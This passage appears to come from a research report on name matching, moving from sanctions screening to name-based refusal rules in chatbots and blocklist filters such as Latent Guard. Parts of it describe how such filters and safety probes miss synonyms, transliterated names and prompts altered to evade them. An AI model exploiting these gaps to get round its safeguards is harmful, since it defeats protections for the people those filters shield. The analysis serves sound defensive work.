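A better comparison of spellings is nearly enough to establish whether a customer is the listed person when the bank can also compare dates of birth. If it can compare only names, even a perfect match is probably someone else, because about ten of the bank's million customers would share both names by chance.

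These figures assume an average name. Under Fellegi and Sunter's formulas, agreement on a rare name counts for more than agreement on a common one. If errors are few, agreement on a surname multiplies the odds by roughly one divided by the share of people who have it. The weight is the base-2 logarithm of that multiplier, so it is about 4 for a surname shared by one person in 15 and nearly 17 for one shared by one person in 100,000. TransUnion's alerts treated a match on Ramirez like a match on any other surname.

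### Two thresholds with a review zone between them

Fellegi and Sunter sort pairs into three groups: links, non-links, and possible links that a person must review. The user first sets limits on the share of different-person pairs that the system may wrongly link and the share of same-person pairs that it may wrongly reject. The system ranks each pattern of agreement and disagreement by *m*/*u*, its probability among same-person pairs divided by its probability among different-person pairs. It links pairs with the highest-ranked patterns until it reaches the first limit, rejects pairs with the lowest-ranked patterns until it reaches the second, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review.

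The permitted false-positive rate has to be extremely low. If a million pairs contain one true match, a rate of 0.1% allows about 1,000 false links.

Suppose the bank accepts matches above 99% and rejects those below 1%. The customer with the transliterated surname and matching date of birth, at 34%, goes to a reviewer, as does a customer with the exact name and no date of birth, at 6%. The reviewer can look for press reports or ask for another document. If a customer has a variant surname and no date of birth, the system rejects the match without anyone seeing the case.

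Adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or differ independently of each other once we know whether the records belong to the same person. Transliteration violates this assumption, because an office that spells a surname by one system will usually spell the forename by the same system. If both names in the example differ and the date of birth agrees, the simple method gives a match probability of only 0.06%, because it counts one difference in transliteration as two separate pieces of evidence. A customer whose names are both spelled differently, like the one Bank of Scotland missed, could therefore fall below the review zone.

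Fellegi and Sunter believed the method would cope well with such violations if the records contained enough identifying information. In *Quality assessment in data linkage*, a chapter for the UK government, Doidge, Christen and Harron point out that calculating a match probability requires stronger assumptions than ranking pairs. It is safer for a bank to use the scores to decide which cases to review first than to treat 34% as the literal probability of a match.

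### Candidate selection

Comparing every record in one file of 100,000 with every record in another produces ten billion pairs. Fellegi and Sunter considered this too many for any computer of their day, and proposed comparing only records whose surnames had the same Soundex code. Soundex keeps a name's first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits. Linkage specialists call choosing pairs this way "blocking", but "candidate selection" is clearer in a discussion of refusals. The system treats every pair it does not select as a non-link, which reduces false links but increases misses.

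Soundex gives the English spelling "Tchaikovsky" the code T221, "Tschaikowski" T222 and "Chaikovsky" C212. A system that compared only names with identical codes would never compare the first spelling with the other two, even if the records had the same date of birth. But it would compare "Chaikovsky" with the politician Chaikivskyi, whose code is also C212. Sayers and colleagues note that such codes were designed for anglicised names.

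Newer systems are more tolerant of spelling variants. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a first search that aims for high recall and a second step that scores the results. But even a perfect second step cannot recover matches the first step missed, such as the Turkish spellings of Arabic names in Huyut's experiment.

Embeddings can widen the first search for candidate matches. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) presents EnsembleLink, which takes the 30 nearest records by embedding and the 30 nearest by short sequences of letters. It then ranks these candidates, at most 60 per query, with a mixture of language models and string measures. Searching a million records for 1,000 queries took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

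Dasanaike compared EnsembleLink with two programs that use the Fellegi–Sunter method, fastLink and Splink. On North Carolina voter records with names and years of birth, all three linked nearly every voter correctly. The two older programs also handled spelling errors, nicknames and dropped middle names when Dasanaike introduced one kind of change at a time. They did badly when the first and last names were swapped between fields, when the surname came first in a single field, and when the names were in different scripts. Extra fields helped every program, and with the full voter record their results converged.

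One of Dasanaike's tests is closer to sanctions screening, where almost no customer has a true match. He removed the correct record for one voter in five, so the right answer for those voters was no link. In this test, fastLink and Splink did better than EnsembleLink when each program used a standard threshold instead of one tuned on labelled examples. A search for the nearest records always returns something, so the system must detect when the nearest record belongs to someone else.

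### A test on sanctions records

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and OpenSanctions published the paper *OpenSanctions Pairs* with a dataset of 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. Each pair has a label showing whether both records describe the same entity. Most labels come from decisions that OpenSanctions' analysts made between 2021 and 2025 while merging sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company records. The analysts could consult outside sources in doubtful cases. Half the records have at least five completed fields, so the test involves far more than comparing names.

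The researchers compared language models with a rule matcher that OpenSanctions had used. Like the Fellegi–Sunter method, the matcher combines weighted evidence from several fields. It uses 18 features covering names, dates, identifiers and other details. The language models received two records and had to decide whether they described the same entity. The table gives some of the results, along with those for a method that always answers "same".

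| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 76.9% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Rule matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original prompt | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned prompt | 98.0% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original prompt | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, tuned prompt | 98.6% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

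GPT-4o's advantage over the rule matcher comes entirely from precision. It missed about nine of every 1,000 true matches, compared with six for the rules. But it wrongly linked about 4% of the pairs that described different entities, while the rule matcher linked about 62%. On this evidence, a language model is much better than the rules at rejecting namesakes and other false matches, but it does not find more variants among the pairs it receives.

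One of the rule matcher's false links involved two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They had the same name and country but different national identity numbers and fathers. The matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, so raising the threshold would hardly have helped.

The matcher's features explain how this could happen. OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms* shows a weight of 0.91 for an exact name match and 0.10 for a matching personal identifier, but no penalty for conflicting identifiers and no feature for fathers' names. In a Fellegi–Sunter calculation, if two records of the same man had the same identity number 98% of the time, a conflict would add about −5.6 to the match weight, dividing the odds of a match by 50. The error came from the choice of features, and a rule can include a better one. The advantage of a language model is that nobody has to anticipate every useful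 kind of conflict.

### A higher score with more missed matches

A higher overall score can hide an increase in missed matches, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that a bank could run itself. The researchers used a program that wrote alternative prompts and tested them on 200 pairs. The tuned prompt raised F1 by nearly two points and reduced false links from 10% of the model's links to 2%, but misses rose from 13 to 60 per 1,000 true matches. That might suit someone tidying a database, but a bank trying not to miss sanctioned customers would probably prefer the original prompt.

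Doidge and colleagues recommend against using F1 to judge linkage because it in effect weights precision and recall differently for different methods, depending on how many links each method makes. They also note that errors can fall unevenly across ethnic groups, which a single overall figure would not reveal. Rather than compare F1 scores, a bank should choose the recall it needs and compare how many false alarms each method produces at that level.

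### How far the benchmark resembles screening

The recall figures in *OpenSanctions Pairs* cover only pairs that passed candidate selection. An index of names, identifiers and other details filtered out pairs with no surface feature in common before the analysts saw them. A record under an unfamiliar alias, with no matching identifier, would not count as a miss because it would never enter the test. The variants hardest for a name rule to catch are therefore the most likely to be missing from the test. Only about 4% of the pairs compare a record in Latin letters with one in another script, so a model could do badly on these and still score well overall.

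Another problem is that analysts did not individually judge a third of the pairs. When they decided that two records described the same politician, OpenSanctions also merged the associated records of offices held, and the benchmark includes the resulting 254,242 pairs as matches. The researchers say that this inflates every method's F1 equally, but it probably inflates weaker methods' scores more. If both methods answered all the automatic pairs correctly, removing those pairs would reduce the rule matcher's F1 from 91% to about 86%, but GPT-4o's only from 99% to about 98%.

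The proportion of true matches matters even more. Since 77% of the benchmark pairs are matches, always answering "same" gives an F1 of 0.87, four points below the rule matcher. In screening, most candidate pairs describe different people. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 candidates are true matches and both methods make errors at the same rates as on the benchmark. GPT-4o would typically find all ten, along with about 39 false matches, so its precision would be about 20%, compared with 99% on the benchmark. The rule matcher would produce about 610 false matches, so using the model would still leave much less work.

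The researchers also did not test deliberate evasion. Most of the records come from public sources, so the models may have read about many of these people during training. That could help them with a minister whose name appears in many languages, but much less with a private person who has asked a chatbot company for protection.

The comparison is somewhat dated. Its newest language models are from late 2025, and OpenSanctions has deprecated the rule matcher and has given customers a different one by default since December 2025.

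### The Federal Reserve's comparison

Allen and Hatfield found that language models cut false alarms by 92%, but in an easier setting. They started with 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists, all from ten Western countries. They paired each with an identical string, an unrelated string, a close match and a close non-match, giving 2,756 comparisons. GPT-4o wrote most of the close cases, and eight models from other developers judged them.

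The string measures gave close matches and close non-matches similar scores. The language models usually gave scores near 0 or 100, so the exact threshold had little effect on their results.

Much of the models' advantage in finding true matches disappeared once Allen and Hatfield cleaned up the text. On raw text, the larger models detected about 40% more matches than the average string measure. They then put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and replaced common abbreviations, such as "ltd" with "limited". The cleaning involved only 17 replacements for organisations and 37 for addresses, but it reduced the models' advantage to about 17%. Against the best combination of string measures, the advantage was 11%. The models' reduction in false alarms remained at around 90% throughout.

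That reduction depends partly on what counts as a different entity. In one of the paper's examples, "Havin Bank Ltd" is a close match for "Havin Bank Limited", and "Haven Banking Co." is a close non-match. GPT-4o generated the non-match, and nobody checked whether a real company called Haven Banking existed. A clerk could easily have written that name by mistake. The name on the passport that got past Bank of Scotland's screening also had changed letters. A model that rejects matches over such small changes will do well in this test but could miss a sanctioned customer with a transliterated name.

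Allen and Hatfield's proposal for saving time closely resembles Fellegi and Sunter's two thresholds, with a language model in place of the human reviewer. The system accepts pairs of strings that are identical or score above 98 out of 100 on a combined string measure, rejects those that score below 45, and sends the rest to a language model. For 400 comparisons, this reduced the average time for the larger models from 180 to 99 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The string measures alone took about seven milliseconds.

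The lower threshold would be risky for transliterated names. Чайковский has no characters in common with "Tchaikovsky", so the pair would score 0, and the system would reject it without sending it to the model, unless other software had already transliterated the Cyrillic name. Allen and Hatfield could not have found this problem in their test, because all ten countries use the Latin alphabet. They also chose both thresholds after looking at results on their own data, which makes the small loss of accuracy less surprising.

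### Rules with better dictionaries, and models as reviewers

OpenSanctions now uses rules and language models for different tasks. For customers' searches, it replaced its earlier matcher with one that relies on a dictionary of names. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* explains that the dictionary has more than 161,000 given and family names with 1.16 million spellings, mostly from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. The entry for Abd al-Karim includes the Turkish spelling Abdülkerim as well as Arabic, Cyrillic and Japanese forms, the kind of knowledge that Huyut's letter comparison lacked.

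OpenSanctions chose rules because they give the same answer every time and a bank can explain them to a regulator. It considers embeddings very good at finding possible matches but less suitable for ruling out false ones. It says its new matcher reduces false alarms and improves matching across scripts, but its announcement gave no recall or precision figures. A dictionary can identify Abdülkerim and Abd al-Karim as the same name, but it cannot determine whether two men with that name are the same person.

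The new matcher handles that second question by reducing the score when other details conflict. A different year of birth lowers the score by 0.15 and a different day by 0.25, on a scale where a perfect name match scores 1. If a search contains only a name, the matcher has no other details to compare, so a namesake gets the full score. OpenSanctions therefore advises customers to supply dates of birth, nationalities or registration numbers where they can.

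OpenSanctions uses language models to merge records in its own database. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a procedure in which ordinary matching finds a plausible pair and two models then assess it separately. One acts as an analyst, and the other looks for reasons to distrust the analyst's decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the models compared two records for substitute members of Austrian municipal councils, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. The string-based score was 0.97, but the model identified Schlins and Schruns as different villages.

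The models also make mistakes that a simple rule would not. When a minister of defence later became prime minister, some models treated the two jobs as evidence of two people. OpenSanctions says it doesn't trust either model on its own. It has published examples but no error rates for the procedure.

### From full records to chatbot requests

A chatbot request seldom contains a date of birth, which was the strongest evidence in the worked example. Nobody can review doubtful cases while the user waits, so a single threshold replaces the two.

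However, the prior odds may be more favourable than in a bank, because people ask about well-known individuals far more often than about their namesakes. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests that name somebody concerns the protected person, and that *m* and *u* are the same as before. A request with the exact full name then has an 86% chance of being about that person, compared with 15% for a request with a similar surname. An exact rule can therefore be fairly accurate for someone famous, while a looser rule still mostly catches other people.

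Context could make up for some of the missing evidence. Suppose 30% of requests about the protected person mention their profession, and 1% of requests about people with similar names mention the same one. A mention of that profession would then multiply the odds that a request is about the protected person by 30, raising the probability from 15% to 84%.

A model applying a name-based refusal rule would need different instructions from those in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. The original prompt told models to look for conflicts, treat missing information as normal, and answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. This works for records that have already passed candidate selection and usually contain several fields. A chatbot request with only a name has no other details that could conflict, so a model following that prompt would identify every namesake as the protected person. Requiring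 positive evidence of identity would avoid these false matches, but it would also let through most requests that give only a variant of the name.

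## Whether a language model recognises one person in two scripts

When a request gives only a name, a language model can still draw on what it learned in training. Its training data may include texts about the Indian independence leader Subhas Chandra Bose under that name and as "Netaji", in English and in Hindi. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models connect two names for the same person when the names are in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The models made many mistakes, but the one the paper examined most closely often held enough information to answer correctly.

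### The name pairs

The researchers took 601 pairs of names from Wikidata. Each pair is a person's main name and another name for the same person, such as a birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Wikidata records both names in Devanagari and in Latin letters, so the researchers could write each pair in either script, or with one name in each, without changing the people or the question.

Each true pair has a matching false pair, in which the second name belongs to someone else, almost always a person with the same occupation. In Lady Gaga's false pair, for example, the second name is Reese Witherspoon's. The researchers used three wordings to ask whether the two names referred to the same person. They asked each version twice, swapping which of the letters A and B meant yes, so that a tendency to choose "A" would give a model no advantage. They compared the model's scores for the two letters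 rather than having it write an answer.

An earlier version of the dataset contained an error that would have exaggerated the difference between scripts. Wikidata lists aliases separately for each language, and some Devanagari names were paired with a different Latin name for the same person. One footballer was "Kepler Laveran Lima Ferreira" in Devanagari and "Pepe" in Latin letters. In all ten examples the researchers list, the Latin name was more familiar. They rebuilt the dataset and checked every pair by hand.

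When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the false pairs in either script. The gap in accepting true pairs was 31 percentage points for those whose Latin spellings were least alike and 21 points for the most similar ones, so it was not due to pairs with nearly identical spellings.

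Pairs with one name in each script resemble the case where a blocklist in Latin letters has to catch a name in a Hindi or Marathi request. Qwen accepted 29% to 35% of these pairs as matches when the question was in Marathi, and 61% to 66% when it was in English. Both results are far better than with two Devanagari names, and the English result is also better than with two Latin names (56%). Comparing names across scripts is therefore not the main difficulty for this model.

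These mixed pairs still contain two different names, so they do not measure how well the model recognises a simple transliteration. The researchers came closer in another test, where they gave Qwen each Devanagari name by itself and checked whether, among 601 candidates, the model's internal state was closest to the one for the same name in Latin letters. Qwen processes text in 28 successive layers, and even at the best layer the closest match was correct for only about half the names. Embedding models designed for search may do better.

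A second dataset, with the names of 374 of the same people in Malayalam script, produced a larger gap. Qwen accepted 48.8% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam. A program transliterated about three quarters of the Malayalam names, but a Malayalam speaker checked them all.

### Opposite errors in different models

Gemma-2-2b, a still smaller model from Google, made the opposite mistake and accepted most of the false pairs. Sarvam-M is a model adapted for Indian languages. The table leaves out Llama's answers to Marathi questions because Llama mostly gave the same letter regardless of the names for two of the three wordings.

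| Model and language of the question | True pairs accepted, Devanagari | True pairs accepted, Latin | False pairs accepted, Devanagari | False pairs accepted, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 28.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-Small 24B, Marathi | 14.3% | 40.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-Small 24B, English | 27.7% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
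| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 47.9% | 67.8% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B, Marathi | 75.2% | 82.0% | 34.4% | 26.1% |
| Sarvam-M 24B, English | 82.7% | 87.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-2b, Marathi | 91.8% | 96.6% | 74.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2-2b, English | 97.3% | 98.1% | 78.3% | 58.5% |

A name rule built on Qwen would miss most variants of this kind, while one built on Gemma would refuse requests about many other people.

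The wording and language of the question matter about as much as the script of the names. Qwen accepted only 9.8% of the true pairs in Latin letters when asked in Marathi whether one name was "another name of" the other, and 51.7% when asked whether both names denoted the same person. Sarvam-M's false acceptances of Devanagari pairs fell from 34% to 3% when the question was in English. A maker who wants to use a model to match names could gain a lot from testing different questions before trying anything more complicated.

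### Why romanising the name does not help

Converting every name to Latin letters before showing it to the model looks like a simple fix. It should also help because Qwen splits a Devanagari name into an average of 16.5 text fragments, or tokens, but its usual Latin form into only 5.7.

Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic romanisation schemes, which cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but did not reliably improve Qwen's answers. The schemes produced the usual Latin spelling for less than 5% of names, writing "mahatma gamdhi" for Mahatma Gandhi and "iliyata" for Eliot. When the researchers substituted the usual spelling, performance rose to the level of the Latin pairs.

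Even if normalisation makes a name look more like its usual spelling, the model may still be unable to use it. A dictionary of accepted spellings, such as the one OpenSanctions uses, would be more useful than a table that converts letters one by one, but only if it contains the name.

### What the internal state adds to the spelling

To find out whether Qwen had the information it needed, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Developers can also use probes as safety monitors. The researchers trained this one only to distinguish true pairs from false ones, using Qwen's internal state at the question mark for pairs in Latin letters. They then tested it on Devanagari pairs for 120 other people.

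The probe scored 0.925 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true pairs accepted and the share of false pairs rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The result seems to show that Qwen had recognised people it failed to identify in its answers.

But a classifier that saw only the two Devanagari spellings scored 0.933. Its five features were the similarity of the letter sequences, the number of shared words, the number of shared characters, the difference in length, and whether the last words matched. These features worked well because most true pairs were longer and shorter versions of one name, while the false pairs usually looked quite different. The probe might have used the same resemblance.

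The researchers therefore chose new false pairs with more similar spellings and trained both classifiers again.

| False pairs, with the question in Marathi | Probe | String features |
|---|---|---|
| Same occupation | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Same occupation, more similar spelling | 0.908 | 0.796 |

The probe had used something beyond those five features. This may have been knowledge of who the people are, but Gopal and colleagues point out that the model could also have learned subtler spelling patterns or which names are familiar. The new test is also only partly matched, because only 25 of the 120 people had close matches. Two versions of one person's name often share most of their letters, and no stranger's name is as similar.

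Only 18 of the 120 true pairs in this test had clearly different spellings, the kind of variant that defeats string matching. The probe accepted seven of them and the string classifier four. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to expect a probe on this model to catch most true aliases.

### A badly placed threshold

Qwen answers yes when its score for yes is higher than its score for no. Subtracting the no score from the yes score gives more information than the answer alone. In the Malayalam test, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of the true pairs, yet a randomly chosen true pair has a higher difference than a randomly chosen false pair 92.5% of the time. With Latin letters the figure is 99.0%, so the script does make the task harder, but far less than one would conclude from the answers alone.

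The researchers then added the same constant to the score difference for every Devanagari pair, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. They chose the constant using other people's names. The table shows results for the original false pairs, with the question in Marathi and scores averaged over the question's six versions. The probe in the table reads the model's state at the second name instead of at the question mark.

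| Method | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen with the added constant | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 |
| Probe | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |
| String features | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |

The constant closed 87% of the gap between Qwen's answers and the probe's. Much of the information had reached Qwen's output, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The string features still did better than the corrected model, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

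Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which rarely suits a name rule. In the earlier example, where 100 of a million requests are about the protected person, accepting 5% of false pairs would mean refusing about 50,000 harmless requests to catch 81 of the 100. The real rate might be lower, since few of the harmless requests would concern someone with the protected person's occupation, but a test with 120 false pairs cannot measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. The researchers also tried a constant chosen under a limit on false alarms, counting each version of the question separately. With that constant, the model accepted 1.2% of the false pairs but only 31% of the true ones.

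The right threshold also depends on the script. With English questions, Qwen accepted 66% of the true pairs when the first name was in Latin letters and the second in Devanagari, compared with 56% when both were in Latin letters. However, its scores separated true from false pairs no better with mixed scripts than with Latin alone. If a company used one threshold for all its users, recall would vary with the script they write in. To correct this, the company would need labelled examples for each script and language.

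The researchers also changed Qwen's internal state directly. They first copied its state from a run with Latin letters into a run with Devanagari. This had the largest effect in the middle layers at the second name, the first point where the model can compare both names. They then computed an average correction from 361 pairs and added it at that position for people outside those pairs. The model accepted 33.5% of true pairs, up from 6.5%, and still rejected 98.5% of the false ones.

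The correction mostly had the same effect as moving the threshold, because it hardly changed how well the scores separated true from false pairs. It also raised acceptance of Latin pairs from 34% to 63%, so the gap between scripts did not shrink with Marathi questions. The constant with a limit on false alarms had worked nearly as well without access to the model's internals.

### How models represent well-known people

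Other researchers have looked for where a model represents a particular person, however the name is spelled. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that do this, using 200 popular entities and prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked neurons by how strongly and steadily each one responded to an entity, dividing the square of its average response by how much that response varied between prompts.

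For Barack Obama, the top neuron was in one of the first layers. Reversing its activity cut a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump hardly changed. The researchers found a neuron with a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities, but for only 26 of the 48 in their "person" category, which includes gods such as Thor.

Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. The short and full forms of "FBI" also led to a single neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. If this held for people in general, a detector could monitor one neuron per person instead of using a list of spellings. But Yona and colleagues tested variants of only those three very famous names. In four models from other families, they found selective neurons for at most 40 of the 200 entities, and a variant led to the same top neuron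 only 30% to 50% of the time.

In the published list of neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. This is probably because the method measures activity at the end of a name, and each pair shares a last word. A detector that relied on such a neuron might raise false alarms over namesakes as easily as a blocklist does, though the researchers did not test this.

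A model can separate namesakes once it has processed the rest of the sentence. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's internal states for different mentions of one entity formed a separate cluster. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at the start but clearly separate by the eighth layer.

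The models scored lower on entities with very different names, such as the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Llama-2 7B scored 0.5 on such names, on a scale where 1 means perfect clusters. The models were weakest on the variants that string matching also misses. The test used entities with at least five mentions, each in a full sentence, so bare names or obscure people would probably be harder.

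Fame matters in other experiments too. According to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), a model's internal state at the end of a name is enough to recover the whole name if that name was frequent in the training data, but not if it was less common. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) proposes that a model's representations of an entity in two languages are more likely to align if the learned facts connecting that entity to others fit only one candidate in the other language. This would make alignment more likely for a head of state, who has many such connections, than for a private person, who may have none.

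Models also seem to depend on Latin spellings when they process other scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers as if each were the last, they found pieces of the word in Latin letters before the Devanagari appeared. This might help explain why familiar Latin names work so well. However, the experiment used ordinary words and a transliteration task, so it does not show that models process people's names this way.

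Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models in 17 languages. A model was more likely to recall a fact in both of two languages if it could translate the names involved, and adding the English name to the question improved recall. Gopal and colleagues got a similar result by adding the usual Latin form beside both Devanagari names, which raised Qwen's acceptance of true pairs from 6.5% to 21.9%. A name rule could use this method only if another component had already worked out the Latin form.

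Claims about how much two languages share inside a model also depend on the measure. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four measures to 21 models and found that the measures disagreed. When they controlled for model size and family, only one measure still predicted how well a model's abilities carried over between languages. Tests like those with the name pairs are safer to rely on because they check the model's answers as well as its internal state.

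### From name pairs to refusals

Qwen's 8.5% miss rate in the name-pair experiment can't be used to infer a leading chatbot's. The models tested have between 2 and 24 billion parameters, and the most capable current systems may make far fewer of these errors. GPT-4o missed very few true matches in the OpenSanctions test, though it had full records to compare. A larger model can also reason before it answers, while the name-pair experiment scored only a single-letter answer.

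The task is also easier than applying a name rule in one respect, because the researchers supplied both names. A real system has to find the name in a longer text and decide which blocklist entry to compare it with. With 1,000 protected people, that could require 1,000 comparisons per request unless the system narrows the list first. However, a real request often contains context that a bare pair of names lacks.

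Everyone in the dataset is in Wikidata, and the spellings are conventional, so the results may be too optimistic for private people, as with the OpenSanctions records. Each false pair combines two people with different names, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model can tell namesakes apart.

A model may know who "Netaji" is and still answer, because the request is harmless or because its developer never told it to protect that person. It may also decline because it does not recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features inside the small model Gemma 2 2B that distinguish entities it knows from those it does not, and that influence whether the chat version declines to answer. If a chatbot answers a question about someone under the usual spelling but declines under a rare one, an outsider might mistake its failure to recognise the name for a name-based refusal rule.

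A model's tendency to refuse may carry over between languages better than its recognition of names. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most research on the inner workings of models uses English, but cites evidence that the internal direction associated with refusal works across languages. If that is right, a model that can refuse requests in Marathi could still answer one it should refuse, because it did not connect the Marathi name with the person the rule protects.

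## Latent Guard: checking a blocklist by meaning instead of spelling

An image generator converts each prompt into embeddings before drawing, so a filter can compare those embeddings with the embeddings of blocklist entries instead of comparing letters. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea against an ordinary word list, using the same entries and prompts. The system was built for the Stable Diffusion models of the time, and newer detectors catch far more, but the comparison still shows what changes when a blocklist matches meaning instead of spelling.

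### How the check works

Latent Guard uses the image model's own text encoder, which turns a prompt into one embedding per token. Liu and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and added a trainable layer on top of it. This layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with the encoder's 63 million.

The layer has to find a listed concept inside a whole sentence. In "a man gets murdered", only the last word matters for the entry "murder", but a single embedding of the sentence mixes that word with all the others. The layer therefore computes a separate embedding of the prompt for each entry on the list. It turns the entry into a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and each token *j* of the prompt into a key, *k*ⱼ, and a value. The weight of token *j* is

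exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists, 128 in the final version. A token gets a large weight if its key points in the same direction as the query. The layer adds up the values in proportion to these weights, repeats the process 16 times in parallel with different queries and keys, and merges the results.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts, each containing a listed concept. The model then rewrote each prompt without the unsafe content, for example turning "a man gets murdered" into "a man gets kissed". Training moves the embedding of the unsafe prompt closer to that of its concept, and pushes away the embeddings of the safe version and of other prompts in the same batch. Without the safe versions, the system was only slightly better than chance at separating prompts that used synonyms from safe ones.

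When a user sends a prompt, the system measures the cosine similarity between each entry's embedding and the prompt's embedding for that entry. It blocks the prompt if any similarity exceeds a threshold.

To add an entry, the maker runs the new word through the encoder and the trained layer and stores the result. This needs no retraining, because the layer was trained to check whether a sentence contains whatever concept it is given. The check is also fast, taking about a millisecond per prompt with 578 entries.

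### Listed words and synonyms

The CoPro dataset has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues used 578 of the concepts for both training and testing and kept the other 145 for testing only. They then replaced the listed words with synonyms from a language model. The table gives accuracy, the share of safe and unsafe prompts that each method classified correctly. The language model in the last column judged each prompt without a blocklist.

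| Test prompts | Word blocklist | Latent Guard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word, concept seen in training | 80.5% | 86.8% | 74.7% |
| Synonym, concept seen in training | 54.9% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Listed word, new concept | 89.5% | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| Synonym, new concept | 48.2% | 82.4% | 75.7% |

With synonyms, the word list did about as well as chance, while Latent Guard's score fell by only about four percentage points. Latent Guard scored almost the same on new concepts as on those seen in training, which supports the claim that a maker can add entries without retraining. On prompts that Liu and colleagues altered to evade filters, its accuracy was 83% for seen concepts and 82% for new ones.

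The trained layer accounts for much of this. When Liu and colleagues compared prompts and concepts using the standard embeddings of CLIP, which supplied the text encoder, accuracy was only 63% for listed words and 56% for synonyms, even with concepts from the training set.

However, the word list was more accurate than Latent Guard for new concepts that appeared under their listed names. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a word list as a first check and running Latent Guard on whatever passes it.

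The word list might have done even better with whole-word matching. The tests with listed words contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so an accuracy of 80.5% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 39%. The list should have missed very few unsafe prompts, since they were supposed to contain a listed word. It must therefore have flagged more than a third of the safe prompts, probably because it used substring matching.

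Latent Guard's two error rates add up to about 26% on the same prompts. If they were equal, it would refuse about 13% of safe prompts. The rate on ordinary traffic could well be lower, since the safe test prompts were rewritten versions of unsafe ones. But the language model that rewrote them was instructed to make them very positive, so the test is weak evidence of how Latent Guard handles neutral requests that mention a listed word, such as a request for a poster against fascism.

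The threshold was part of the problem. When unsafe prompts contained listed words seen in training, a randomly chosen one scored closer to the list than a randomly chosen safe prompt 98.5% of the time, which should allow an accuracy well above 86.8%. But Liu and colleagues used one threshold for all the CoPro tests, including those with synonyms, where the unsafe prompt scored closer about 91% of the time. The best threshold depends on the kind of variant, as it did with Qwen and names in Devanagari.

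### No results for named people

Liu and colleagues mention names only once, when they explain that a maker might want to add a new US president's name to the blocklist after an election. They report no test of this. *AlignGuard* (2024), which later reused the 723 concepts, lists their seven categories as hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. None of these is for individuals.

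The synonym test is the closest substitute for a test of aliases, since a synonym is to a concept roughly what an alias is to a person. But common words and their synonyms will have appeared in a huge number of the captions used to train the encoder, while a private person's nickname may never have appeared in any. The tests also didn't include misspelled or transliterated names.

### Why people are harder than concepts

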